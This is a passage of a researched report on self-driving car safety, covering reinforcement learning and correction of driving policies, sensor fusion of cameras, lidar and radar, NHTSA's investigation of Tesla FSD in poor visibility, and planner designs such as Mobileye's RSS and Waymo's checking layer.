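Self-play works especially well in games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Driving also requires coordination, and more than one convention can work. If all the simulated cars in Texas kept to the left, they could reach their destinations safely, and the reward would not push them to switch sides.

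Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They say Gigaflow's developers needed nine individually tuned reward terms to get natural driving. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) describe milder versions of the problem in *SPACER*, such as accelerating unnaturally to reach a goal or swerving too sharply to avoid a collision. They added a reward for actions that a large model of human driving considered likely, which cut the distance between simulated and recorded paths from 12.7 to 4.1 metres.

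Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would be enough. They first cloned a small sample of human driving and froze the resulting policy as an anchor. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, while minimising:

loss = self-play loss + λ × KL(anchor ‖ policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the anchor's, and λ sets how strongly to penalise that difference. If the anchor brakes with 90% probability and the new policy with 50%, the divergence is 0.37. If the new policy brakes only 1% of the time, it rises to 3.8. The penalty therefore discourages behaviour that people would rarely choose, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

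The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 nine-second scenes among replayed human traffic.

| Training method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

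Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of a model trained on 2,500 times as much data. But the car left the road more than twice as often as with self-play alone, so the combined rate of the two failures fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%.

An at-fault collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes equals about one every 21 minutes of driving. Real drivers would prevent some of these by braking, but the replayed drivers can't react. The experiment shows that a little human data can make a policy trained by self-play more compatible with human drivers, but the policy was still far from safe enough for the road.

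### Correcting a policy that copies people

Many developers already have a policy that imitates human drivers, and they can correct it instead of starting over. Three studies from autumn 2026 compared such corrections with training on more human driving. Da Col and colleagues tested two camera-based models. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues) used records of drivers taking back control of production cars in China. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues) adapted openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system.

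| Study and model | Original score | After copying more human driving | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Col and colleagues: TransFuser | 26.5 | 12.8 | 41.8 |
| Da Col and colleagues: VaVAM | 3.9 | 25.2 | 37.1 |
| Ren and colleagues: production model | 70.9 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| Gao and colleagues: openpilot | 37.7 | 76.6 | 90.7 |

Correction scored better than further copying in every case. The scores are out of 100 and come from simulations built from real recordings, but the tests differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

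Da Col and colleagues trained a teacher by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator. A camera-based student then drove in a realistic simulator, and the teacher supplied the action to take from each position the student reached. This is DAgger with a trained policy in place of the human expert. In a separate experiment with simplified inputs, the student needed 6,800 practice runs to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. The teacher had used 22 million runs, but none required camera images.

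The corrected models were still poor drivers. TransFuser averaged only 430 metres between at-fault collisions or departures from the road, up from 230. It caused a collision in 23% of scenes, up from 10%, which the researchers attribute to the car driving further before something went wrong.

Ren and colleagues used mistakes on real roads to train a self-driving car. Their 11,162 recordings show what the car was doing before a driver took over and how the driver corrected it. Copying these corrections can teach the car bad behavior, because people often react late and sometimes take over when the car's plan was fine. So the researchers created alternative paths, some with the same correction starting 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and others that varied the car's own plans. They trained a network to choose among these alternatives, and used its choices to replace about a third of the recorded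 paths in the six seconds before a takeover.

The retrained model passed 81.6% of 587 difficult simulated cases. In one of them, it braked earlier and harder for a pedestrian whom the original model had hit. Direct copying helped less overall and did slightly worse than the original model when another vehicle cut in.

### Moving before the human did

The openpilot study did not use reinforcement learning either. When the car drifted in simulation, a program with access to the map supplied a path back to the lane. This taught openpilot to follow routes and turn at junctions, which it couldn't do before. Directly imitating the human drivers in the same training scenes lowered the score by seven points. A recording shows what the human did from the human's position, and the same action may be wrong for a car that has ended up somewhere else.

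The training did not improve braking. The final policy caused a front collision in about 15 of 433 scenes, the same number as before the corrections. Without a hand-written rule that limited the car's speed behind other vehicles, the number rose to 76.

Gao and colleagues could compare the car's timing with the recorded human driver's in 35 front collisions. In 31 of them, the car was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. Many of the front collisions happened when the car turned left or set off from a stop line into traffic.

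The researchers' design may partly explain the collisions. Their corrections could make the car go faster but never slower, and the benchmark penalised slow driving. The replayed traffic also couldn't brake for a car that arrived early. Even so, the collisions show a danger in rewarding progress, as NAVSIM also does, because the hesitation that lowers a human driver's score sometimes prevents a crash.

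### What companies say about their own cars

Waymo says it uses reinforcement learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large-scale closed-loop simulation with feedback signals for "reinforcement learning during training". Waymo (2026) later presented a simulator that generates camera and lidar data for rare situations, including ones its fleet has never encountered.

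Tesla's public account is less clear. It told European regulators that the network at the core of FSD learns to imitate good human driving. According to a summary of a talk by Ashok Elluswamy, posted on social media by Sawyer Merritt, Tesla also uses a learned simulator for testing, training and reinforcement learning. Both can be true, since a company can train a model by imitation and then improve it with rewards. But the summary is weak evidence of what runs in customers' cars.

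*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports closed-loop training in a simulator that generates video, but Xiaomi evaluated the resulting policy on 1,000 NAVSIM scenes, not by its record on the road. Da Col and colleagues wrote in September that nobody had yet demonstrated reinforcement learning on end-to-end models at the scale needed for superhuman driving.

Waymo hasn't said how much of its cars' behaviour comes from reinforcement learning and how much from imitation, hand-written rules or better sensors, so outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed to its 82% reduction in injury crashes.

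## Do lidar and radar make self-driving cars safer than cameras alone?

Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar, while Tesla's FSD relies on cameras to detect its surroundings. In most published tests, adding lidar or radar data helps software locate cars and pedestrians more accurately, especially in the dark. Nobody has yet measured how many injuries the extra sensors prevent on public roads.

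### What the sensors measure

A camera captures fine detail and colour, which lets software read a traffic light or tell a pedestrian from a signpost. But a camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to estimate it from an object's apparent size, its movement between frames, or the difference between two cameras' views.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to measure distance. An echo from a pedestrian 30 metres away returns after 200 billionths of a second. Because lidar supplies its own light, darkness hardly affects it, but its measurements are farther apart at longer distances. The lidar used in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) had scan lines 0.4 degrees apart. About 12 of those lines would cross an adult's body at 20 metres, but only three at 80 metres.

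Radar does the same with radio waves. It also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in the echo's frequency. Radio waves pass through fog with little scattering, but automotive radar is poor at separating objects that are close together. The radar on Bijelic's test vehicle had a resolution of one degree, or 87 cm at 50 metres, so a pedestrian next to a parked car could appear as part of the car.

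A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, so a person stands out against a cold road even without any lighting. Bijelic and colleagues had one on their test vehicle but left it out of their main comparison of detection scores.

In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes by more than a set amount. According to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, the camera can time those changes to within 1 to 10 millionths of a second. It can also handle a brightness range of at least a million to one. A conventional camera handles about a thousand to one, though many automotive cameras handle more. But an event camera doesn't measure absolute brightness, so it records little when neither the car nor the scene is moving.

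| Sensor | Darkness | Glare | Fog | Rain and snow | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dim, noisy image | Parts of the image wash out | Contrast fades with distance | Drops or snow cover the lens | Objects hide one another |
| Lidar | Little effect | Little effect | Droplets scatter the pulses | False echoes, fewer real ones | Few points on small, distant objects |
| Radar | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Weaker echoes in severe weather | Neighbours merge, and bounced echoes create false objects |
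| Thermal camera | No effect | Little effect | Dense fog absorbs the radiation | Wet surfaces reduce contrast | Warm walls and engines hide people |
| Event camera | More noise | Little effect | Contrast fades with distance | Falling drops trigger signals | Moving backgrounds trigger signals |

### Three ways to combine them

Suppose a person in dark clothes is crossing an unlit road 40 metres ahead. The camera image contains a faint patch, and the lidar returns a handful of points. The radar echo is weak, and because the person is walking straight across, the radar measures the same closing speed as it would for a road sign.

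Late fusion lets separate software for each sensor look for objects, then combines the results. If each program reports only what it considers more likely than not to be a pedestrian, all three may report nothing, and there is nothing left to combine. Passing on the strength of the evidence avoids this:

odds of a pedestrian = prior odds × camera ratio × lidar ratio × radar ratio

Each ratio is how many times more likely the sensor's reading would be with a pedestrian there than without one. If the prior odds are 1 to 100 and the ratios are 5, 20 (for lidar) and 4, multiplying them together gives odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The lidar evidence alone would give only 17%. The multiplication is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent.

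Early fusion combines the raw data before any software detects objects. It places the lidar points on the camera image, so one network receives the faint patch and the cluster of echoes together. The sensors must be precisely aligned, because at 40 metres an error of half a degree would shift the points by 35 cm, enough to put some of them on the background instead of the person.

In intermediate fusion, each sensor has its own network that turns its data into numerical features, such as edges and shapes. The system then combines the features, often on an overhead map of the scene, before deciding what is there. This keeps weak evidence that late fusion may discard, and the system can learn to give the camera less weight in the dark.

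### When two sensors miss the same hazard

Suppose a car has two channels, each consisting of a sensor and its software, and each channel misses one hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same hazard one time in a million.

The benefit shrinks quickly if some misses have a common cause. Let p be each channel's miss rate and β the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting both:

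P(both miss) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If β is 5%, this gives 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about one in 20,000.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss | Compared with independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | — |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times as often |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 51 times as often |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 201 times as often |

Weather can make a camera and a lidar miss the same hazards, even if one sensor's miss never causes the other's. If each misses 0.05% of hazards in clear weather and 50% in dense fog, and 0.1% of hazards occur in fog, then each misses about one in 1,000 overall. But in fog both miss the same hazard a quarter of the time, so overall they both miss about one hazard in 4,000. That is 250 times the one in a million expected if their misses were independent overall.

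Radar has fewer of a camera's physical weaknesses than a second camera does. But no sensor on the car can detect a child completely hidden behind a van, and mislabelled training data can cause errors in the software for every sensor.

The calculation also assumes that the car brakes when either channel reports a hazard. That rule causes roughly twice as many false alarms as a single channel would, if both channels produce them equally often. A car that brakes only when both channels report a hazard will have far fewer false alarms but will miss almost twice as many hazards as a car with one channel. Developers therefore have to decide what the car should do when its sensors disagree.

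### Detection scores with and without lidar

The most common evidence on sensors comes from tests of software that detects objects in recorded scenes. Researchers score the software by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the software finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested detectors on K-Radar, a set of recordings made in varied weather. Adding lidar to a system that used cameras and radar raised its score for locating cars from 41.5 to 66.4, and adding it to a second system raised the score from 46.7 to 64.9. They also tested a lidar and radar system without a camera, which scored 77.5. Adding a camera in the simplest way raised that to only 77.8, while their own method raised it to 82.0.

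These scores depend heavily on measuring distance, which lidar does directly. If software places a 4.5-metre-long car more than 1.5 metres too far ahead, the test counts the car as missed. At a distance of 60 metres, that error is only 2.5% and would rarely change how a following car should drive. The improvement from lidar is real, but the original systems may have noticed some of the cars they lost points for.

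In *SAMFusion*, Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2025) reported scores for detecting pedestrians in recordings from northern Europe. Their system also used a gated camera, which flashes infrared light and opens its shutter after a short delay. Light scattered by nearby fog arrives before the shutter opens, so it doesn't wash out the image. The table shows night-time scores by the pedestrian's distance.

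| Sensors | Up to 30 m | 30–50 m | 50–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Two cameras side by side | 46 | 22 | 12 |
| Lidar | 69 | 48 | 15 |
| Camera and lidar | 72 | 61 | 21 |
| Camera, gated camera, lidar and radar | 75 | 68 | 27 |

The camera-only methods date from 2019, so their results are a poor guide to the best camera software of 2026. But the lidar-only method is no newer, so age doesn't explain its lead over them. Errors in estimating distance may again be a more important reason, because placing a pedestrian about half a metre too near or too far is enough to count as a miss.

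The longer ranges matter more at higher speeds. If a car brakes firmly on a dry road after a half-second delay, it needs about 15 metres to stop from 25 mph, 39 metres from 45 mph and 75 metres from 65 mph. A robotaxi on slow city streets mostly needs to detect people within 30 metres, but on a fast, unlit road it needs to detect them farther away, where every system in the table did much worse.

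Palladin and colleagues also added sensors one at a time to the same basic design. Adding radar to a camera and lidar raised the score for pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away from 28.6 to 35.0 by day, but only from 20.8 to 21.0 at night. Adding the gated camera then raised the night-time score to 26.9. How much a sensor helps therefore depends on which others the car already has and on the driving conditions.

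### Fog, snow and a covered lens

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 km through northern Europe to record bad weather. They trained their detectors only on clear conditions, then tested them on fog, snow and rain. The table gives the detectors' scores for the hardest-to-detect cars. Dense fog means visibility below 100 metres.

| Sensors | Clear weather | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 67.8 | 75.0 |
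| Gated camera | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Lidar | 54.6 | 24.6 |
| Radar | 8.2 | 13.0 |
| All four, early fusion | 68.6 | 67.1 |
| All four, late fusion | 69.5 | 63.2 |
| All four, adaptive fusion | 79.5 | 76.7 |

The camera's score rose in fog because the foggy scenes were simpler, with less traffic and fewer hidden cars. It also beat lidar partly because the test scored where a car appeared in the image instead of how far away it was. But lidar's score fell by more than half in those simpler scenes. In a fog chamber with visibility below 50 metres, lidar's range fell to about 25 metres.

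Two of the fusion methods did worse in dense fog than the camera alone. They were trained in clear weather, when the sensors usually agree, so misleading lidar data made their detections worse in fog. The study's late-fusion version combined the sensors' features just before the final detection step.

The adaptive method gave less weight to parts of each sensor's data that contained little information, which it measured by entropy:

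entropy = −Σ p_i × log(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of pixels in a small patch that have brightness i. A uniform grey patch of fog has an entropy of zero, while a patch containing the edge of a car has a higher entropy. This kept the combined system ahead of the camera in dense fog, but only by 1.7 points, compared with 11.7 in clear weather.

Park and colleagues found a similar effect when snow, rain or fog completely obscured the camera. Without a camera, one lidar and radar system scored 38.8 in those scenes. When the researchers added the obscured camera and trained the whole system together, the score fell to 25.4. Their method, which estimates how reliable each part of the image is, raised it to 38.4. Letting the system learn its own weights didn't work reliably and in one case lowered the overall score.

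Adding lidar improved one camera and radar system in every type of weather tested, but the gain fell from 31 points in normal conditions to 21 in fog and nine in heavy snow. Lidar is therefore a poor substitute for slowing down or stopping in severe weather.

Thick fog is also rare. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that it occurs during 0.01% of typical driving in North America. Even if crashes were 100 times as frequent per mile there, crashes in thick fog would make up only about 1% of the total. Better detection at night could prevent far more crashes, because people drive in the dark every day.

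### The time between camera frames

A faster sensor could help even in good weather. Cameras for driver assistance typically capture 30 to 45 frames a second, which leaves 22 to 33 milliseconds between frames. In *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (*Nature*, 2024), Gehrig and Scaramuzza used an event camera to fill those gaps.

One network processed each ordinary image, and a second updated the detections as individual pixels registered changes. With a camera taking 20 pictures a second, the combination responded as quickly as a camera taking 5,000 would, but produced only about as much data as one taking 45. Over the 50 milliseconds after an image, the score of a detector that used only that image fell by 10.8 points if it treated objects as stationary and by 6.4 if it projected their motion in a straight line. The combined system's score rose by 0.7 points over the same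 period.

At 25 mph, a car travels 37 cm in 33 milliseconds. If it would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian, braking 33 milliseconds later means hitting them at about 5 mph. Gehrig and Scaramuzza argue that the benefit of reacting sooner can be larger when a person is partly hidden or badly lit, because software may need 0.1 to 0.5 seconds of images to confirm that someone is there. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 6.9 metres in that time.

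Faster ordinary cameras could provide much of the same benefit, though they produce more data to process. The image-only detector's score fell by up to 6.9 points between frames at 30 frames a second, but by only 0.7 at 120. The study used recordings, so it measured how well the system detected objects between frames, not how many collisions a car would avoid.

### Braking for pedestrians at night

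Track tests are more closely related to injuries because they measure whether the car slows down in time. In 2022, IIHS began testing automatic emergency braking in the dark, using a pedestrian dummy that either crossed the road or stood at its edge. Only four of the first 23 vehicles tested earned the top rating.

In a separate study of real crashes, IIHS found about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among cars with pedestrian emergency braking, but no clear benefit on unlit roads at night. This is strong evidence that darkness was a serious weakness of the systems then on the road. But neither the tests nor the crash study compared otherwise identical cars with different sensors, so they can't show how much lidar, radar or a thermal camera would have helped.

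### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

The official evidence most directly relevant to camera-only driving comes from a US investigation of Tesla. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in which drivers were using FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine such crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal.

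Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It added software to warn the driver when the cameras' view was too poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software either failed to detect the poor view or gave no warning until immediately before impact. The agency also found other crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

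Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it filed a federal report on the fatal crash. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting had eliminated glare problems. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still didn't know which cars had it.

The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March. NHTSA (2026) says it will assess whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time to respond. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

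In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for much more evidence in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It requested everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", as well as the distances at which FSD's sensors can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asked why Tesla had changed a poor-visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and whether efforts to reduce false braking had caused FSD to miss more real hazards.

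Tesla's answer was due on 12 August. The investigation still appeared to be open on 5 December, according to an AI-generated article by 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*. NHTSA has not announced a recall or concluded that the lack of radar caused the crashes.

Radar might well have helped in the cases where FSD failed to detect a vehicle ahead, since glare, fog and dust barely affect it. But glare blinds human drivers too, and nine crashes over billions of miles don't give a crash rate. NHTSA also says limits in Tesla's data may have led to underreporting. NHTSA's findings are good evidence of how a camera-only system can fail, but not of how many crashes radar would prevent.

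### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla argues that cameras are enough because people drive by sight. Roads, signs and signals are designed for human eyes, so a car with good cameras and good enough software should be able to drive with the same information. The car also has advantages over a person, because FSD's eight cameras cover every direction at once, without interruption.

This shows that driving by sight is possible, but not that it is the safest option. Human drivers sometimes hit pedestrians they didn't notice in the dark, so a developer that wants its cars to be safer than human drivers has a reason to use sensors that people don't have, such as lidar and radar.

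Elon Musk objects to extra sensors mainly because they can contradict one another and confuse the system. 试驾备忘录 reports that Tesla developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it because it added more noise than useful information. The fog and covered-lens experiments support part of this argument, since a failing sensor did make some systems worse. But in both studies, the system recovered when it learned to give that sensor less weight. Conflict between sensors is therefore a reason to design fusion carefully, and it can also show that one of them has failed.

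Musk was reportedly less absolute in private. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing Electrek, says he once wrote that high-resolution radar and vision together would be better than vision alone, but that no suitable radar was available. It also says Tesla engineers warned him that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. These accounts are second-hand, and better radar has since come onto the market.

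False alarms were also a concern with Tesla's driver assistance, and removing radar didn't end them. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into complaints that Teslas slowed down unexpectedly. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in July 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard.

Cost is a better argument for leaving sensors out, at least in private cars. A camera-only system that prevented 40% of crashes would prevent more in total than a more expensive one that prevented 60%, if it was in more than one and a half times as many similar cars. But lidar has become much cheaper. 试驾备忘录 says that in China it now costs thousands of yuan, or hundreds of dollars, and appears in cars that sell for around 100,000 yuan. Cost matters even less for a robotaxi, because $5,000 of extra sensors would add 2.5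 cents a mile over 200,000 miles.

A camera-only car can also compensate for poor visibility by slowing down. With a half-second delay and firm braking on a dry road, a car that can detect obstacles 60 metres ahead can drive at up to 57 mph and still stop in time. At 30 metres, the limit is 39 mph. Tesla changed how FSD controls its speed in bad weather in a version released in November 2026. Slowing down can help only if the car recognises that its view has deteriorated, an ability NHTSA is investigating.

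### Why Waymo and Tesla can't settle it

Waymo has much stronger evidence of safety than Tesla, but that doesn't show how much lidar contributes. The companies' cars use different software, training data and maps, and they drive on different streets. Most of Tesla's miles also come from private cars with a person supervising. Even in a comparison of only driverless cars, sensors could account for all, some or none of a difference in crash rates.

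Comparing Teslas from before and after 2021, when the company removed radar, would have a similar problem because the software has also changed many times since then. Tesla reports its European fixed-route test results by weather and time of day, but every car used the same cameras, so the results can't show what another sensor would add.

A fair study would start with identical cars equipped with cameras, lidar and radar. Developers would train one version of the software with all three and another with cameras alone, using the same recordings and the same amount of computing. Switching off the lidar in software trained to rely on it would understate how well a camera-only system can drive.

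Researchers could first run both versions on the same recorded trips and count the hazards each one missed and the hazards both missed. The redundancy calculation depends on the second count. They could then test both versions on a track with pedestrian dummies, in darkness, artificial fog and low sun, without telling the people scoring the tests which version was driving.

For a trial on public roads, a computer would randomly choose which version drove each car each day. Both groups would then encounter similar streets, traffic and weather. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the millions of miles needed in each group would be about:

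n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the two versions' crash rates per million miles. If the version with all the sensors had Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the camera-only version had 50% more, each group would need to drive about 117 million miles. Waymo's fleet could drive the total of 234 million miles in a little over a year at its early 2026 pace. If the camera-only version had only 20% more crashes, each group would need about 644 million miles, and the trial would take more than six years.

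The trial would also have to protect the public from whichever version turned out to be less safe. The camera-only cars could keep their lidar connected to an emergency brake. Instead of waiting for injuries, researchers would then compare how often the brake prevented a likely collision, although they would have to judge which collisions would really have happened.

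## Does the design of the driving software affect safety?

Two cars with identical sensors can respond differently to the same scene because their software turns the sensor data into a path in different ways. Developers disagree about how much of that work to give to one learned model and how much to leave to separate parts that engineers can inspect. Simulation tests offer some evidence about which approach is safer, but public crash data don't.

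### One blocked view, four designs

Suppose a driverless car is waiting to turn from a side street onto a main road, where traffic has priority. A parked van blocks the view to the left and may be hiding an approaching car.

In a modular design, perception software sends the planner a list of detected objects in a format that engineers have defined. The hidden car isn't on the list. If the format has no way to mark the area behind the van as unseen, the planner will treat it as empty road. If the format can mark it, engineers can write a rule that makes the self-driving car creep forward until it can see far enough. After a crash, engineers can also check whether perception or planning was at fault. The drawback is that the list leaves out anything engineers didn't think to include, such as headlights reflected on a wet road, which might reveal the hidden car.

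An end-to-end system could learn to use the reflection, because one network handles everything from the camera image to the path. It could also learn to creep forward, because human drivers do. But if most of the recorded drivers pulled out slightly too early, the network will too, and engineers can't simply edit a rule to correct it. Tesla told European regulators that FSD's path comes from "a continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla considers incompatible with traditional rules-based regulation. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as other developers of end-to-end systems.

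A hybrid design adds a separate layer that checks the learned planner's path before the car follows it. If the path would have the car pull out with only 20 metres of the main road in view, the layer can reject it and make the car wait. This works only if the layer's input shows that the view is blocked. If the layer relies on the same incomplete list of objects as the planner, it will approve the path.

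Other models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo line, reason in language before acting. At the junction, such a model might write that the van hides traffic from the left and that the car should edge forward. General knowledge could help it in unusual scenes, such as when the van's driver gets out and signals the car to wait. But generating the words takes time, and the path the model plans isn't necessarily based on them.

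### A following distance with a proof

The best-known rules for a checking layer come from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argued that test mileage could never provide enough evidence of safety. They wanted no more than one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they estimated for human drivers. They calculated that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which developers would have to repeat after every change to the planning software.

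They proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules designed so that a car following them never causes a collision. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

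Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until then, and brakes at 5. The front car can brake at up to 8. The minimum distance is:

10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29 metres

The proof is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car must start braking within ρ seconds, and the formula allows for that delay. It therefore either regains a safe distance or stops without hitting the car in front, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks to the minimum. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and a similar one for cars driving towards each other in the same lane.

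The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 34 metres and will hit it unless it brakes harder than the formula assumes. A larger b_max would cover more cases, but at the extreme the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and stay 54 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. The proof also assumes that the front car doesn't reverse and that the rear car's sensors, software and brakes work correctly.

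RSS also has a rule for blocked views. At the junction, the car must allow for a vehicle hidden by the van and approaching at any reasonable speed. Suppose regulators set the maximum reasonable speed at 40 mph, with a one-second response time for the other driver and the same acceleration and braking as before. By the following-distance formula, that driver needs 58 metres to stop behind a stationary car, so the turning car should creep forward until it can see at least that far. At 60 mph, which would count as unreasonable under RSS, the other driver would need 111 metres, so the two cars could still collide.

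Mobileye says that RSS guarantees the automated car will never cause an accident. This guarantee depends on RSS's definition of cause, under which a road user is responsible for a collision if they broke the rules beforehand. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light too close for the car to stop, the car isn't responsible. A car could therefore follow RSS perfectly and still injure people, and crash statistics such as Waymo's would count those injuries.

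### Mobileye's two separate channels

RSS assumes that the car perceives the road correctly, so Mobileye also needs reliable perception. It uses two channels, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. Each must detect everything relevant and build its own complete model of the scene. According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy*, RSS then checks each model separately. The company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that uses only radar and lidar.

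Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says this reduces the data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. The arithmetic is plausible if the channels fail independently. If each channel misses a critical object once in 10,000 hours, both will miss one in the same hour once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a miss would be enough to validate each channel, whereas testing the combined system directly would take 300 million.

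But testing the channels separately can't show that their failures are independent. If 1% of each channel's misses came from a shared cause, both channels would fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as Mobileye's argument implies. Developers would need about three million hours of joint testing to rule out a rate that high. Separating the channels also loses some of the benefit of early fusion.

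In an investor presentation, Mobileye extends the idea to decisions where a majority vote doesn't work, such as where the lane is. Three systems could give three different answers. Instead, a "primary" system proposes an answer, a "guardian" judges whether it is valid, and a "fallback" supplies another answer if the guardian rejects the first. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails independently with probability ε, the combined error is:

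3ε² − 2ε³

With ε at one in 1,000, that is about three in a million, though failures with a common cause would again raise it.

Mobileye has kept this approach as end-to-end systems have spread. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) argues for combining several specialised models with fixed rules, because core safety principles "don't need to be learned". In September, Mobileye (2026) still described RSS as foundational to its cars. In another document, Mobileye (2026) reports that in March the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended its safety management system for Level 4. The recommendation is evidence about how the company manages risk, but it doesn't show how often its cars crash.

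### Waymo's learned driver and its checker

Waymo's current design combines elements of the modular and end-to-end approaches. According to Waymo, one part of its model fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while another uses camera data and a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Engineers can train all these parts together, using errors in the final path to adjust how the model processes sensor data. But the model also outputs recognisable objects and road features, which other software can check.

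Waymo first trains models that are too large to run in a car, then trains smaller ones to copy them. A separate layer in the car checks every path the smaller models propose. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this layer applies physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and says it incorporates reinforcement learning, so unlike RSS, it isn't purely a set of written rules.

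Waymo calls the layer independent, but it earlier described a decoder that both generates the paths and produces signals for checking them. If the main model misses a pedestrian, the checker could therefore miss them too, unless it has its own perception. Waymo doesn't explain how much the main model and the checker share.

A check against traffic law also depends on accurate facts. In the Austin school-bus incident of January 2026, a month after Waymo described the layer, a remote worker had given the car incorrect information.

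Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". His view is worth taking seriously because Waymo has tried such systems, but the company gives no crash or simulation figures for those systems. As Axios points out, Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument, because higher safety standards favour the company with the longest record.

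### When hand-written rules beat learning

The best-known comparison of rule-based and learned planners comes from nuPlan, a simulation benchmark that gives each planner the exact positions of nearby objects. In 2023, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed beat the learned planners of the time. It simulates several paths along its lane at different speeds and follows the one that scores best. The table shows scores out of 100 that *DriveZero* compiled in September 2026.

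| Planner | Method | Standard set, recorded traffic | Standard set, reactive traffic | Hard set, recorded traffic | Hard set, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned with human examples | 68.6 | 64.1 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| Flow Planner | Learned with human examples | 90.4 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Plan-R1 | Learned with human examples | 89.0 | 87.7 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
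| CaRL | Reinforcement learning, no human examples | 93.9 | 93.1 | — | — |
| *DriveZero* teacher | Reinforcement learning, no human examples | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |

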